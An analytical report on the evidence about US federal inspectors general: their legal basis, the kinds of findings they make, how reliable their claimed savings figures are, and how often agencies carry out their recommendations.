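# Do Inspectors General Improve Agencies? The Evidence on Savings, Compliance and Performance

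## What inspectors general do, and what counts as improving an agency

An inspector general (IG) heads an independent audit and investigation office, called the office of inspector general (OIG), inside a US government agency. OIG staff examine the agency's spending and programs and the conduct of its employees and contractors, and the inspector general reports the results to both the head of the agency and Congress. Supporters point to tens of billions of dollars a year in potential savings. Critics, including the political scientist Paul Light, have argued for decades that inspectors general catch fraud and broken rules more readily than programs that do not work. The dispute is also relevant to private organizations. For example, an AI developer that set up an audit unit reporting to both management and the board would want to know what sort of weakness such a unit tends to find.

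### The Act of 1978

Federal agencies had internal auditors and investigators before they had inspectors general. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2019) traces the modern office to a congressional investigation of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which found widespread mismanagement and weak audit and investigative units. A House committee recommended putting those units under one official who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programs. Congress created that post in 1976 and a similar one at the Department of Energy in 1977. The Inspector General Act of 1978 extended the model to 12 more agencies, and Congress has expanded it several times since.

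In the U.S. Code, Congress directs the offices to promote "economy, efficiency, and effectiveness" in the running of an agency's programs and to prevent and detect fraud and abuse in them. These two aims call for rather different work. A fraud investigator starts with a suspected wrongdoer and knows what would count as success. Someone assessing effectiveness has to start with the program's purpose, and may find that the program fails even though everyone in it is honest and follows the rules.

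The Act also requires the inspector general to keep both the agency head and Congress informed of problems and of progress in correcting them, an arrangement known as dual reporting. Under the U.S. Code, an inspector general in a large department works under the general supervision of the agency head or the next officer down, and no one else in the agency. Neither may stop an audit or an investigation. The President may remove the inspector general but must give both houses of Congress written reasons at least 30 days beforehand. Inspectors general have less protection in many smaller bodies, where the agency head appoints them and can remove them.

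Inspectors general report to Congress every six months. If a problem is "particularly serious or flagrant," the inspector general sends a report to the agency head, who must pass it on to Congress unaltered within seven days. The Congressional Research Service notes that inspectors general cannot enforce their recommendations, so the agency decides whether to act on them.

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) coordinates the offices and publishes their combined results. CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists over 70 offices with about 13,800 employees and a combined budget of about $3.9 billion, excluding the intelligence agencies' offices, whose budgets are secret. That year the offices issued 1,999 audit, inspection and evaluation reports and closed 15,916 investigations. The system has been shrinking since the dismissals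 of inspectors general in 2025. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026), the average office in a Cabinet department had 19% fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024. In the first half of fiscal 2026, these offices issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024.

### Audits, inspections and investigations

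Inspectors general investigate employees, contractors and grantees suspected of misconduct. These investigations can end in prosecution, a fine, dismissal or a ban on government contracts. Inspectors general also audit and inspect programs, which usually results in recommendations.

Audits are harder to distinguish from inspections and evaluations. Auditors follow standards from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body. Inspectors and evaluators follow CIGIE's *Quality Standards for Inspection and Evaluation* (2020), the "Blue Book", which CIGIE presents as a flexible framework for timely work. The audit standards require more evidence and documentation. An audit also tends to cover a whole program, while an inspection may cover one facility or one aspect of the program, though the Congressional Research Service warns that the two can have much the same scope. It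 gives the example of long waits for medical care at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where the inspector general's auditors reviewed waiting times across several facilities in a regional network, inspectors examined access and quality of care at one facility, and investigators pursued employees who had allegedly manipulated the waiting-time figures.

The choice of method does not determine whether an inspector general examines if a program works. The inspector general's office for the Architect of the Capitol, the agency that looks after the buildings of Congress, defines evaluation in *Inspections and Evaluations Division* as assessing the "design, implementation and/or results" of a program. An evaluation can therefore meet this definition without covering results.

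### Compliance, performance and technical findings

For this report, the type of finding matters more than which division of the office made it. A compliance finding is that someone did not follow a law, rule or internal procedure. A performance finding concerns whether a program achieves its purpose, and at what cost. A technical finding is that a system does not work or is unsafe, as shown by a test, measurement or calculation.

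Suppose a state health department supplies free vaccines to 200 clinics, and auditors review the program. Their compliance finding is that 60 clinics cannot produce the required temperature logs and training records. Their performance finding, from comparing vaccination records with the number of eligible children, is that 55% have had their doses, against a target of 90%. Their technical finding, from putting their own thermometers in the clinics' refrigerators, is that 30 refrigerators run warm enough to spoil vaccine.

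Any one of these can be true without the others. One clinic may keep perfect logs from a broken thermometer, while another has lost its paperwork but has a refrigerator that works. An auditor who reads only the logs will pass the first clinic and fault the second, even though the first has the faulty equipment. And even if every refrigerator in the state works, the children may still not come.

The categories overlap. Rules set storage temperatures, so a refrigerator that is too warm is also a breach. The finding is technical because somebody measured the refrigerator, and the result would be worrying even if no rule existed.

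*Vaccines for Children Program* (2012), by the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), describes a real case close to the invented one. Evaluators visited 45 providers in a federal program that supplies free vaccines and measured the temperatures in their storage units for two weeks. Most readings were within the required range, but at 76% of the providers the vaccines spent at least five hours in total outside it, which can weaken them. All 45 providers had recorded temperatures that differed from the evaluators' measurements, and 38 lacked some required documents, as Healio (2012), a medical news service, reported from the same evaluation.

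The stated objective of that evaluation was solely to assess compliance with the storage and handling requirements, both by providers and by the bodies overseeing them. The technical finding came from the evaluators' decision to bring thermometers, since the providers' logs alone would have given them the wrong temperatures. The finding has limits. The evaluators drew the 45 providers from the five grantees, out of 61, that ordered the most vaccine, and they identified a risk to children's protection but did not count how many children were left unprotected.

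Eleven years later, in *CDC's Vaccines for Children Program Recipients Did Not Conduct Site Visits* (2023), HHS OIG examined a narrower question about the same program: whether state and local health agencies had visited providers on the schedule required by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs it. Auditors reviewed three years of visit records and found that 11,499 of 39,120 providers (29%) had not had their compliance visit on time. The sample was much larger than in 2012, but the audit checked whether visits took place and did not measure refrigerator temperatures again.

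### What a "performance audit" may be about

Counting performance audits can't show how much attention inspectors general pay to results, because the label is too broad. The current rules are in GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known to auditors as the Yellow Book. This edition applies to performance audits that begin on or after December 15, 2025, and replaces the 2018 revision, which GAO had updated in 2021. Most of the audits researchers have studied so far therefore fall under older editions, but the 2018 text had the same four categories of audit objective.

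GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements*, the part of the standards that defines the kinds of audit (the initials stand for generally accepted government auditing standards), sets them out:

- Program effectiveness and results, including economy and efficiency. An auditor might determine whether a program produced the results it was meant to produce, or whether its unit costs could come down.
- Internal control, meaning the policies and checks by which managers keep a program on course. An auditor might determine whether performance figures are complete and accurate, or whether sensitive information is safe from unauthorized use.
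- Compliance with laws, regulations, contracts and grant agreements. Here the question might be whether benefits went only to people who were eligible for them.
- Prospective analysis, where the auditor assesses forecasts, budgets or policy options under stated assumptions.

A performance audit can have one or several of these objectives. An audit limited to whether health agencies made their site visits on schedule would qualify, even though it would not examine whether the program protects children. Counting performance audits therefore overstates how many audits concern results. The first category, "effectiveness and results," is also broad. GAO's examples of its objectives include determining whether an agency follows sound procurement practices and how far it has progressed in implementing legislative requirements.

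A tally of performance audits also leaves out evaluations under the Blue Book, which can be about results. This error runs in the other direction and is probably smaller. To know what inspectors general look at, one has to read their reports and classify the contents.

Performance findings also differ in whether they show a program's effect. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training text for government auditors, separates "traditional" findings, which compare what exists with what is required, desired or achievable, from "impact" findings, which attribute a result to a program. According to the text, performance auditors have always focused mostly on traditional findings. A traditional finding can still concern performance, such as when vaccination coverage falls short of a target. But an auditor who reports 55% coverage has not shown how many of the vaccinated children would have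 gone unvaccinated without the program.

### From a finding to a better outcome

GAO's *Requirements* for evidence break a finding into four elements: the criteria (what ought to be the case), the condition (what is the case), the cause of the difference, and its effect. Auditors need to develop only the elements their objective calls for. The cause matters most for what follows, because a good recommendation is meant to remove it. If the refrigerators are warm because clinics bought cheap dormitory models, retraining the staff who keep the logs will not fix the problem.

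Between a finding and a benefit to the public lie several steps, and the inspector general controls only the first two.

| Step | In the invented vaccine program | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Auditors measure refrigerators that run too warm | They read the logs and never open a refrigerator |
| Recommendation | Replace the faulty units and check the thermometers | The advice concerns record-keeping alone |
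| Agency action | The health department issues a new equipment rule | It disagrees, or agrees and does nothing |
| Changed operations | Clinics install refrigerators that hold their temperature | Clinics certify that they comply and keep the old units |
| Better outcome | Fewer children receive weakened doses | The faulty units held little vaccine to begin with |

Reports, recommendations and indictments are an inspector general's outputs, while outcomes are the changes in the agency or for the public. Critics apply the same distinction to the programs under audit. The Congressional Research Service quotes a comparison between counting the people who show up for job training and counting those who get and keep a job. *U.S. Inspectors General* (Johnson and Newcomer, 2019), which draws on case studies and a survey, cautions that the usual measures, such as dollars saved and successful prosecutions,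 do not fully capture the difference inspectors general make and may sometimes overstate it.

The vaccine program shows how far apart the steps can be. In 2012 CDC concurred with all four of HHS OIG's recommendations, including one to ensure that health agencies met their oversight requirements. The evaluators had also found that the agencies' site visits did not effectively keep providers following the rules over time. The 2023 auditors then checked whether such visits had taken place. Many had not, which CDC blamed on staff shortages and the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if every visit had been on time, that would have shown only that the health agencies were doing what they were told, not whether the visits had become more useful.

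### The counterfactual question

If an outcome improves, the inspector general deserves credit only for the part of the improvement that would not have happened otherwise. GAO applies the same test to government programs. When an audit aims to estimate a program's impact, the "effect" is the change that auditors can identify and attribute to the program.

The answer is not obvious for the site visits. Before HHS OIG began its audit, state auditors in several states had already reported overdue visits. HHS OIG recommended, among other things, that CDC develop an action plan to enforce the visit requirements by July 1, 2023, a date that CDC itself had planned, and CDC agreed. If visits have since become more punctual, part of the credit may belong to the state auditors, part to CDC's own plans and a good deal to the end of the pandemic. Knowing that HHS OIG made the recommendation and CDC agreed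 to it is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

Counting findings can also understate an inspector general's effect, because it misses deterrence. If a clinic manager replaces an old refrigerator because inspectors might visit, the program has improved, but no report will mention it. Such benefits would have to be weighed against drawbacks that also go unreported, such as the hours staff spend answering auditors or the work managers avoid because it might look bad in an audit.

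An inspector general's effect also depends on what the agency would have instead. The alternative could be no audit at all, or an internal audit unit like those agencies had before 1976, which answered to management alone. The second comparison isolates what independence and dual reporting add, but it is much harder to make because nearly every large agency now has an inspector general.

Different kinds of evidence cover different steps, from an inspector general's findings to the outcome. Studies of report content cover the findings. Reported savings mostly reflect recommendations, along with sums that courts order or defendants agree to pay. Records of closed recommendations show what the agency did, or at least what it said it did. Surveys collect opinions about the later steps, while case histories can follow one agency through every step but offer no comparison. A technical test measures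 a system's condition directly and, if repeated after the repair, shows the change in operations. Experiments and natural experiments can both measure the outcome and estimate what it would have been without an audit, by comparing places that auditors visited with similar places that they did not.

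## The money inspectors general say they save

Supporters of inspectors general often begin by comparing the savings the offices identify with their budgets. By CIGIE's count, the offices identified about $65.6 billion in potential savings in fiscal 2025 on a combined budget of about $3.9 billion, or roughly $17 for every dollar spent on them. Most of the $65.6 billion is money that the government might save or collect later. How much of the total counts as a benefit depends on what each part of it represents.

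### What makes up the $65.6 billion

| Component | Fiscal 2025 | Per dollar of budget | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds put to better use | $22.9 billion | $5.9 | Money that auditors say an agency could use more efficiently if it acted on a recommendation |
| Questioned costs | $22.1 billion | $5.7 | Spending that auditors say broke a rule, lacked documentation or was unnecessary |
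| Investigative receivables and recoveries | $20.6 billion | $5.3 | Fines, restitution and settlements, whether or not anyone has paid them yet, plus voluntary repayments |
| Total | $65.6 billion | $16.8 | |

Without the audit figures in the first two rows, the return falls from about $17 to about $5. The $5 figure is rough. The $3.9 billion pays for auditors as well as investigators, so the return on investigators' costs alone would be higher. But the $3.9 billion doesn't include what the FBI, other law enforcement agencies and prosecutors spend on many of the same cases.

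The audit figures are amounts that inspectors general recommended, whether or not any money was saved. CIGIE notes that managers may disagree with all or part of a recommendation, and some recommendations they accept are not carried out.

Questioned costs can include money that was spent properly, so they don't measure losses. In the six months to September 2023, the inspector general's office at the Small Business Administration (SBA) questioned $3.8 billion. Nearly all of it came from one audit of pandemic aid to restaurants, according to SBA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023). Over 20,000 recipients had not filed a required report on how they used their money, so the auditors questioned all $3.5 billion that those recipients had received. Some recipients may have misspent the aid, but the total would also include all the aid given to a restaurant that paid its staff and forgot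 to file the report. The SBA agreed to seek the missing reports and recover money if necessary. The auditors also found 23 recipients who were ineligible for the aid, and the SBA agreed to recover $39 million from them. That is about 1% of the $3.5 billion, and much closer to what most people would call savings.

Funds put to better use can be equally hard to interpret. DOL OIG's *COVID-19* (2023) reported that states had left unused nearly $5 billion from a temporary unemployment program, and that the Labor Department needed a plan to return it to the Treasury. Such a recommendation fits the category, which includes releasing money that an agency has set aside. But the states had not spent the money, so returning it would not undo any wasteful purchase. The gain to taxpayers depends on what would have happened to the money without the recommendation.

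The investigative figure is the most reliable of the three, because most of it comes from court orders or settlements. But it includes money the government may not have collected, since CIGIE counts restitution when a court orders it. CIGIE gives the example of a Nevada man whom a court ordered to repay over $11 million after he gambled away pandemic loans in Las Vegas and bought luxury cars and real estate. How much the government recovers will depend largely on the value of the two vehicles and three properties he had to forfeit. The total counts his case the same way as that of a telecommunications company and its owner, who had already paid over $128 million in penalties and restitution.

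People often drop these qualifications when they repeat the number. In an interview with Federal News Network, Mark Lee Greenblatt, then chair of CIGIE, spoke of over $93 billion in "potential savings" for fiscal 2023. The outlet introduced the interview by saying that the recommendations saved the government $100 billion. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, likewise described the fiscal 2024 total as savings. A document from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee puts the potential savings from 19 dismissed inspectors general at $25 billion more than the $150 billion that Elon Musk projected for his Department of Government Efficiency, though neither figure is money the government had saved.

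### Swings from year to year

CIGIE's tables for the past ten years, in billions of dollars, give a sense of how stable each component is.

| Fiscal year | Funds put to better use | Questioned costs | Investigations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 22.7 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| 2017 | 22.1 | 10.6 | 21.9 | 54.6 |
| 2018 | 21.1 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 49.3 |
| 2019 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 40.8 |
| 2020 | 16.5 | 16.8 | 19.7 | 53.0 |
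| 2021 | 55.6 | 7.0 | 12.1 | 74.7 |
| 2022 | 47.4 | 16.1 | 6.6 | 70.1 |
| 2023 | 74.6 | 7.5 | 10.9 | 93.1 |
| 2024 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 18.4 | 71.2 |
| 2025 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 65.6 |

The 2018 figure given here for funds put to better use corrects a misplaced decimal point in the original, which printed $21.1 billion as $21.1 million. The error carries into CIGIE's ten-year total of $302.8 billion, which should be $323.9 billion.

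Funds put to better use rose fivefold between 2019 and 2023 and then fell by almost two thirds in a single year. The quality of the offices' work is unlikely to have changed that much. The headline return can also move in the opposite direction from the return on investigations. In fiscal 2023, Greenblatt put the headline return at $26 per dollar on a budget of about $3.5 billion, but investigations alone brought in about $3 per dollar. By fiscal 2025, the headline return had dropped to $17, while the investigative return had risen to about $5.

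A few audits can account for much of the national total. The amount in the SBA's restaurant audit alone equals nearly half of all the costs that inspectors general questioned in fiscal 2023. Ten reports that the Labor Department's inspector general (DOL OIG) issued in one half-year, apparently the second half of fiscal 2022, identified $29.6 billion in funds that could be put to better use. The inspector general at the Department of Housing and Urban Development found over $7 billion more that year (HUD OIG 2023). If the dating is right, these two offices produced about three quarters of the government-wide figure.

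The 2023 peak of $74.6 billion is harder to explain, because CIGIE's table gives no breakdown by office. HUD OIG (2024) reported $982 million for the year, and the Defense Department's inspector general identified only $34 million. DOL OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* gives $6.3 billion for April to September 2023. The inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA, reported $6.8 billion in monetary benefits of every kind for the second half of the year. Even if all of TIGTA's sum belonged in this category, these figures would add up to about $14 billion, less than a fifth of the total. Pandemic aid plausibly accounts for much of the rest, since the figures were high from 2021 to 2023, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to confirm this.

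Individual offices' figures vary even more. The inspector general at the Defense Department (now the Department of War) reported $2.4 million in questioned costs for the first half of fiscal 2023 in its *Semiannual Report to the Congress*, and $1.7 billion for the second half. The Veterans Affairs inspector general reported a return of $4 per dollar for the half-year to March 2023 and $28 two years later. The office's ratios imply that its spending grew only from about $100 million to about $118 million per half-year, so nearly all of the change came from the amounts it identified. Michael Missal, who then led the office, said on its podcast that its main concern was its impact on veterans, which sometimes made the monetary figure fluctuate.

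### How much of the money arrives

In 1982 GAO checked an early version of these statistics. The President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency, which then coordinated the inspectors general, had announced $2.1 billion in taxpayer savings for the six months to September 1981. This included $388 million in "audit recoveries", which the Council defined as money that managers had actually recovered after an audit. GAO's *Validity and Comparability of Quantitative Data Presented by the President's Council* focused on the two agencies that had reported 73% of those recoveries, the Department of Transportation and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal property and purchasing.

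Transportation had claimed $190 million, made up of $51 million in questioned costs that managers had agreed with and $139 million in costs that the department said it had avoided. Its officials could not tell GAO how much they had recovered in those six months. The nearest available figure was the $20.2 million recovered on costs that the department had disallowed in fiscal years 1978 to 1980. GSA had claimed $92.2 million, which its officials said was potential cost avoidance. It had recovered $1,000 on costs disallowed over the same three years.

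Dividing the recoveries by the claims would not give a collection rate, because the two came from different audits and collection takes time. But the Council's figures were wrong by its own definition, because it had published potential savings as recoveries. GAO attributed much of the gap at Transportation to definitions that officials said they had not had time to follow.

The $2.1 billion also included Transportation's $139 million twice, once as a recovery and once as an avoided cost. The Defense Department claimed $537.9 million for changes to two Air Force weapons programs that managers had confirmed in December 1979, well before the period began. At Agriculture, one official correctly reported a one-time saving of $253 million, and another then changed it to $253 million a year.

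GAO also found double counting of contract audits. The Defense Contract Audit Agency checks contractors' costs for many departments. Defense reported all $3.5 billion of the audit agency's results as its own, while NASA and three other agencies reported their shares again. GAO could document about $68 million of overlap, or 2% of the Defense figure, but the contract auditors could not separate out their work for most departments. In its fiscal 2025 report, CIGIE acknowledges that more than one inspector general may still report the same contract audit, but it does not estimate how often this happens. For investigations, it tries to remove duplicates.

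After GAO's review, the Council planned to replace "audit recoveries" with "total amounts referred for recovery" and to show actual recoveries only as a portion of that total. It reasoned that collecting the money is the job of program managers. That is fair, and auditors aren't to blame when an agency fails to bill for the money. But taxpayers gain nothing from money that is never billed, so a total based on recommendations can't measure what the public gets.

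Recent figures from the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare and Medicaid, also suggest a wide gap between the costs auditors question and the money they expect to be recovered. *OIG Semiannual Report Results Summary Fiscal Year 2023* (Kusserow, 2023) lists $1.5 billion in questioned costs from the inspector general's audits and $283.5 million in expected audit recoveries, or 19% as much. *HHS Inspector General outlines enforcement actions for second half of fiscal year* (Medical Economics, 2024) gives $1.2 billion and $82.7 million, or 7%, for the second half of that year alone. These percentages aren't collection rates either, because the expected money has yet to arrive and may not come from the same audits as the questioned costs. To calculate a true collection rate, auditors would have to track each overpayment until the provider or the state had repaid it, and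 see proof of the payment.

The lag between audits and collections can also make an office look better than its recent findings would suggest. In the half-year to March 2025, HUD OIG reported $387.4 million in collections and about $50 million in newly identified funds and questioned costs, so some of the money collected must have come from earlier audits. In fiscal 2022, by contrast, it collected just over $18 million from audits while identifying over $7 billion for better use.

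At the fiscal 2025 budget, the offices would still cover their costs if the government gained just 6% of the $65.6 billion because of their work, and the investigative results make that quite likely. But the published totals don't show where the actual return falls between breaking even and $17 for every dollar spent.

GAO also reports financial benefits from its own work, recording $67.5 billion for fiscal 2024 against a goal of $50 billion, according to Government Executive (2024). One of its claims for fiscal 2023, like the Labor audit, concerns unused pandemic money. After GAO reported on unspent COVID-19 funds, Congress passed the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, which required certain agencies to return them. According to MeriTalk, GAO credited its reporting with $27.1 billion in savings. GAO claimed these savings after Congress acted, whereas an inspector general can count funds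 put to better use as soon as the recommendation appears. Waiting for action excludes recommendations that agencies ignore, but it doesn't settle who deserves the credit, because Congress might have taken back the unspent money without GAO's reports.

### Why some offices report much higher returns

*Sometimes cutting budgets raise deficits* (Hudak and Wallack, 2015), a Brookings Institution paper, makes the fullest comparison between offices. It divides inspectors general's receivables by their budgets for 2010–2014, covering the Cabinet departments and a few independent agencies. The mean annual return was $13.41 for every dollar of budget, and the median was $6.38. A few very high returns pulled up the mean. The Interior Department's 2013 return, for example, was exceptional largely because of a settlement with BP over the Gulf oil spill.

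Hudak and Wallack used the most final figures that each office published, but they included questioned costs and funds put to better use, so their returns are not cash returns. Their results correlated almost perfectly with those of most offices that publish their own ratio. This confirms that they and the offices made similar calculations, but it doesn't show whether the money arrived. In a footnote, they mention that the Defense Department had reported $9.3 billion in potential and actual recoveries in a budget request, when its actual returns were only $2.2 billion.

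The Social Security Administration's inspector general had the highest return, and it stayed high from year to year. The Justice and Treasury inspectors general returned less than a dollar for each dollar of their budgets. Hudak and Wallack attribute the pattern to the agencies' work, since offices with high returns tend to oversee agencies that hand out money through benefits, grants, loans and contracts. Social Security was paying out over $800 billion a year, and its inspector general had a budget of about $102 million. If that office identified improper payments worth 0.1% of the benefits, it would report a return of nearly eight to one. An inspector general who mostly examines management and staff conduct has no comparable volume of payments to check.

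So a high ratio may reflect the agency more than its inspector general. An excellent office at the Justice Department could score below a mediocre one at Social Security. Changes in one office's ratio over time are a slightly better guide to its performance, but the swings at Veterans Affairs and Defense suggest that even these need several years of data.

### What another dollar would bring

People often use the ratio to argue about budgets. Hudak and Wallack reason that when Congress cuts a dollar from an office that returns more than a dollar for each dollar it spends, more than a dollar goes uncollected and the deficit grows. This assumes that the last dollar of the office's budget brings in as much as the average dollar.

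Suppose an office spends $100 million and recovers $1 billion, an average return of $10 per dollar spent. If its managers take the most promising cases first, the last $1 million might pay for minor cases that recover only $500,000. Cutting that $1 million would then save the government $500,000, despite the high average. But an extra $1 million could also return more than the average, for instance if the office had turned down a billion-dollar fraud case because it had no investigator free. We can't tell from the average alone which situation an office is in.

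The study's case history of tax enforcement at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) illustrates the difference. The enforcement division is not an inspector general, but it has better data. In 2014 it brought in $9.80 for each dollar spent. Examining tax returns brought in $4.80 per dollar and collecting unpaid tax brought in $20.50, so the effect of an extra dollar would depend on which of these it paid for. The IRS's budget fell by 11% between 2010 and 2014. Enforcement revenue dropped by 13% at first but had nearly recovered by 2014, and the average return had risen. Hudak and Wallack attribute this to greater efficiency and conclude that the division deserved more money. The figures would also fit if the division had dropped its least productive work, in which case the cuts cost less revenue than the average return implies.

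Yuen's doctoral dissertation, *Federal Offices of Inspectors General* (2019), gives slightly more direct evidence on the effect of staffing. Yuen compared 40 offices over fiscal years 2016–2018, checking whether the number of staff per million dollars of agency budget was related to criminal charges, financial recoveries and questioned costs per employee. He found no relationship between staffing and charges or questioned costs per employee, and a possible one with recoveries.

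Yuen's results are per employee, so the absence of a relationship means that he did not find lower output per person in the more heavily staffed offices, as one might expect if each new auditor had less to find. It does not mean that extra staff achieve nothing. The finding is mildly encouraging for those who want larger budgets, but Yuen compared different offices, and the agencies they oversee differ in ways that affect the results. To learn how much an additional employee adds, researchers would need to study similar offices that gain or lose staff for reasons unrelated to how much there is to find. Yuen also identified an efficient range of staffing, from about 1.4 to 27 employees per billion dollars of agency budget. The top of that range is about twenty times the bottom, and he warns against treating the range as a target.

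### Benefits without a dollar figure

Defenders of inspectors general reasonably reply that the ratio misses much of their value. Hudak and Wallack left out deterrence because they could not estimate its dollar value, and argue that including it would only raise the returns. Prevented losses can also go uncounted even when investigators can estimate them. In June 2025, prosecutors, with help from the inspector general at Health and Human Services, charged 324 people over alleged health care fraud schemes with intended losses of more than $14.6 billion. According to CIGIE, the vast majority of that money never reached the perpetrators. The investigative total will include only what courts order or the accused repay. Even so, the size of the deterrent effect is unknown, so a reader can't just add a generous allowance for it to the $17.

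Other work has no natural dollar value. Missal said on VA OIG's podcast that numbers are "only a part of the story" and described a review in which his staff visited 70 medical facilities and found security weaknesses, including too few police. His office's return of $4 per dollar excluded its oversight of patient safety and the quality of care.

Even when safety work produces a dollar figure, the figure may not reflect the work's value. Following an investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general, a court convicted a helicopter firm and its executive officer of offenses that included fraud involving unapproved aircraft parts, which had led to serious injury or death. The fines and assessments that CIGIE lists come to about $5.2 million. That is less than a six-hundredth of the amount for the missing restaurant paperwork, although grounding dangerous helicopters is surely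 the greater service. An auditor who finds a vaccine refrigerator running warm might have no dollar amount to report.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, points out in *Rating the Watchdogs* that each inspector general decides how to calculate return. One may count a single year of reduced waste and another may count five, so the same audit would look five times as valuable in the second office. POGO wants a more standardized measure, along with fewer statistics and more description of work on health, safety and constitutional rights. HUD OIG has started tracking the non-monetary benefits that follow when HUD acts on recommendations.

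Hudak and Wallack propose that every office publish its return in its budget request, counting the money when an audit or investigation closes. They would also average returns over three to five years and exempt offices with a return above one from across-the-board cuts. A common definition would make the offices easier to compare, but it would not by itself separate the money that auditors recommended, the money that managers agreed to pursue and the money that arrived. Reporting those three figures side by side would be more informative than any single ratio. Hudak and Wallack acknowledge that the exemption would give agencies a reason to massage their numbers. It might also draw inspectors general toward audits that produce large dollar figures and away from questions that produce none, such as whether a system is safe.

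## Recommendations: how many are carried out, and what closure proves

The savings totals include a recommendation as soon as it is issued, so they are little evidence of what the agency does next. Inspector general offices track that separately, keeping each recommendation open until they accept that the agency has dealt with it. GAO does the same for its own recommendations, and its *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025 states that agencies carried out 77% of them within five years. Inspectors general count the recommendations carried out in several ways, and the proof they accept for closing one ranges from finished work to an acceptable plan.

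### From draft report to closure

The Veterans Crisis Line answers calls from veterans at risk of suicide. In February 2016, VA OIG published seven recommendations about how the line's staff responded to callers and checked the quality of their work. *Statement of Inspector General Michael J. Missal* (Missal, 2019), given to a House subcommittee, describes what happened to those recommendations and the procedure that every VA OIG recommendation goes through.

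The VA OIG sends a draft report to the responsible managers, who comment on the facts and say whether they agree with each recommendation. If they agree, they must supply a plan and set their own completion date. Managers almost always agree. They refused in about 1% of their responses between fiscal 2017 and early 2019.

Ninety days after publication, and every quarter after that, a follow-up team asks the department what it has done and whether it thinks the recommendation can be closed. The VA OIG office that wrote the report then decides, and it requires proof of action rather than a promise. For example, if VA OIG recommended staff training, managers must produce a syllabus and a schedule showing that regular training is under way. These documents are reasonable evidence of training, but they don't show that staff now do their jobs better.

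The seven Crisis Line recommendations stayed open for more than a year. After receiving new complaints, VA OIG reviewed the service again. In March 2017 it reported, among other weaknesses, that staff had failed to respond properly to a veteran over several calls, and it made 16 more recommendations. It closed the original seven in July 2017. It closed the last of the 16 in March 2018, after accepting the department's plan for carrying it out. The plan may well have worked, but closing that recommendation doesn't show that anyone had followed the plan.

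The Defense Department's inspector general also requires documents before closing a recommendation. According to DoW OIG's *What are recommendations?*, the office closes a recommendation when the department has done enough to meet the recommendation's intent. It calls an open recommendation "resolved" once managers have agreed to act, even if they have not yet acted. DoD OIG's *Compendium of Open Office of Inspector General Recommendations* (2022) lists 17 exceptions from the previous year, which the office closed although the department had not carried them out. Fourteen of them concerned operations in Afghanistan, which had ended.

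HHS OIG's *Recommendations Tracker* uses the label "Closed Unimplemented" for recommendations that were closed without being carried out. In July 2025 the office applied it to all four recommendations from an audit of New York's health insurance marketplace, three of which concerned $20.4 million that the state might have had to repay. The four don't appear on the list of open recommendations, so a reader who checks only that list could not tell them from recommendations that had been carried out.

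### The backlog since 2012

In December 2012 the leaders of the House oversight committee asked for the most important recommendations that agencies had not carried out. DOT OIG, the inspector general's office at the Transportation Department, replied that it had 637 open recommendations from 217 reports. The table lists that count with later ones from other offices. The 2018 Defense figure comes from ExecutiveGov, a news site, and the others come from the offices themselves.

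| Date of count | Office | Open | Age | Dollar value attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Transportation | 637 | Oldest from 2004 | – |
| March 2018 | Defense | 1,558 | – | $2.3 billion, on 33 recommendations |
| March 2019 | Veterans Affairs | 536 | 133 over one year | Over $3.0 billion |
| March 2022 | Defense | 1,425 | 310 four years or more | $6.1 billion, on 50 recommendations |
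| March 2023 | Defense | 1,354 | 398 four years or more | $5.9 billion, on 40 recommendations |
| March 2025 | Defense | 1,505 | 412 four years or more | $10.1 billion |
| September 2025 | Defense | 1,440 | 324 four years or more | – |
| September 2026 | Health and Human Services | 1,051 | – | – |
| September 2026 | NASA | 101 | – | – |

The total number of open Defense recommendations has changed little in recent years, but the number open for four years or more nearly doubled, from 255 in March 2021 to 486 in September 2024. It then fell to 324 a year later, according to DoD OIG's report for the second half of fiscal 2025. The office issued three follow-up evaluations of longstanding health care recommendations between July and September 2025, which may account for part of the drop. NASA's backlog is much smaller, but NASA also receives far fewer new recommendations. NASA OIG's *Semiannual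 Report* (2026) records only 13 in six months.

The inspectors general's shared public database showed 13,120 open recommendations across the government in what appears to be late 2024, and 12,877 in April 2026 or later. (The later count is dated by its use of the Department of War title, which DoD OIG's *Guidance for use of Department of War Secondary Titles* (2026) introduced that April.) In both counts, more than 2,000 had been open for over five years. The number open for less than a year fell from over 4,000 to under 4,000. The Partnership for Public Service has found that inspectors general in Cabinet departments are completing fewer audits, so the backlog may have shrunk partly because they are making fewer new recommendations.

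The largest dollar figure, $175 billion, comes from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee document on the dismissed inspectors general. This is the potential savings attached to open recommendations at 19 offices in early 2025, including $34.4 billion at Health and Human Services and $18.5 billion at Social Security. These are auditors' estimates, like those in the annual savings totals, and have the same weaknesses. They also come from a small minority of recommendations. At Defense in March 2022, only 50 of the 1,425 open recommendations had a dollar value.

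### Why recommendations stay open

Outright refusal explains few of the delays. Paul, a former assistant inspector general at the Department of Energy, observes in *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open* (2026) that agencies sometimes agree on paper while having no plan to act. In March 2022, for example, the Defense Department and its inspector general had not settled on a remedy for 80 recommendations. In 79% of these cases, managers had not adequately explained what they would do, and some of those managers had formally agreed. The 1% refusal rate at Veterans Affairs is less reassuring because agencies can agree without planning to act.

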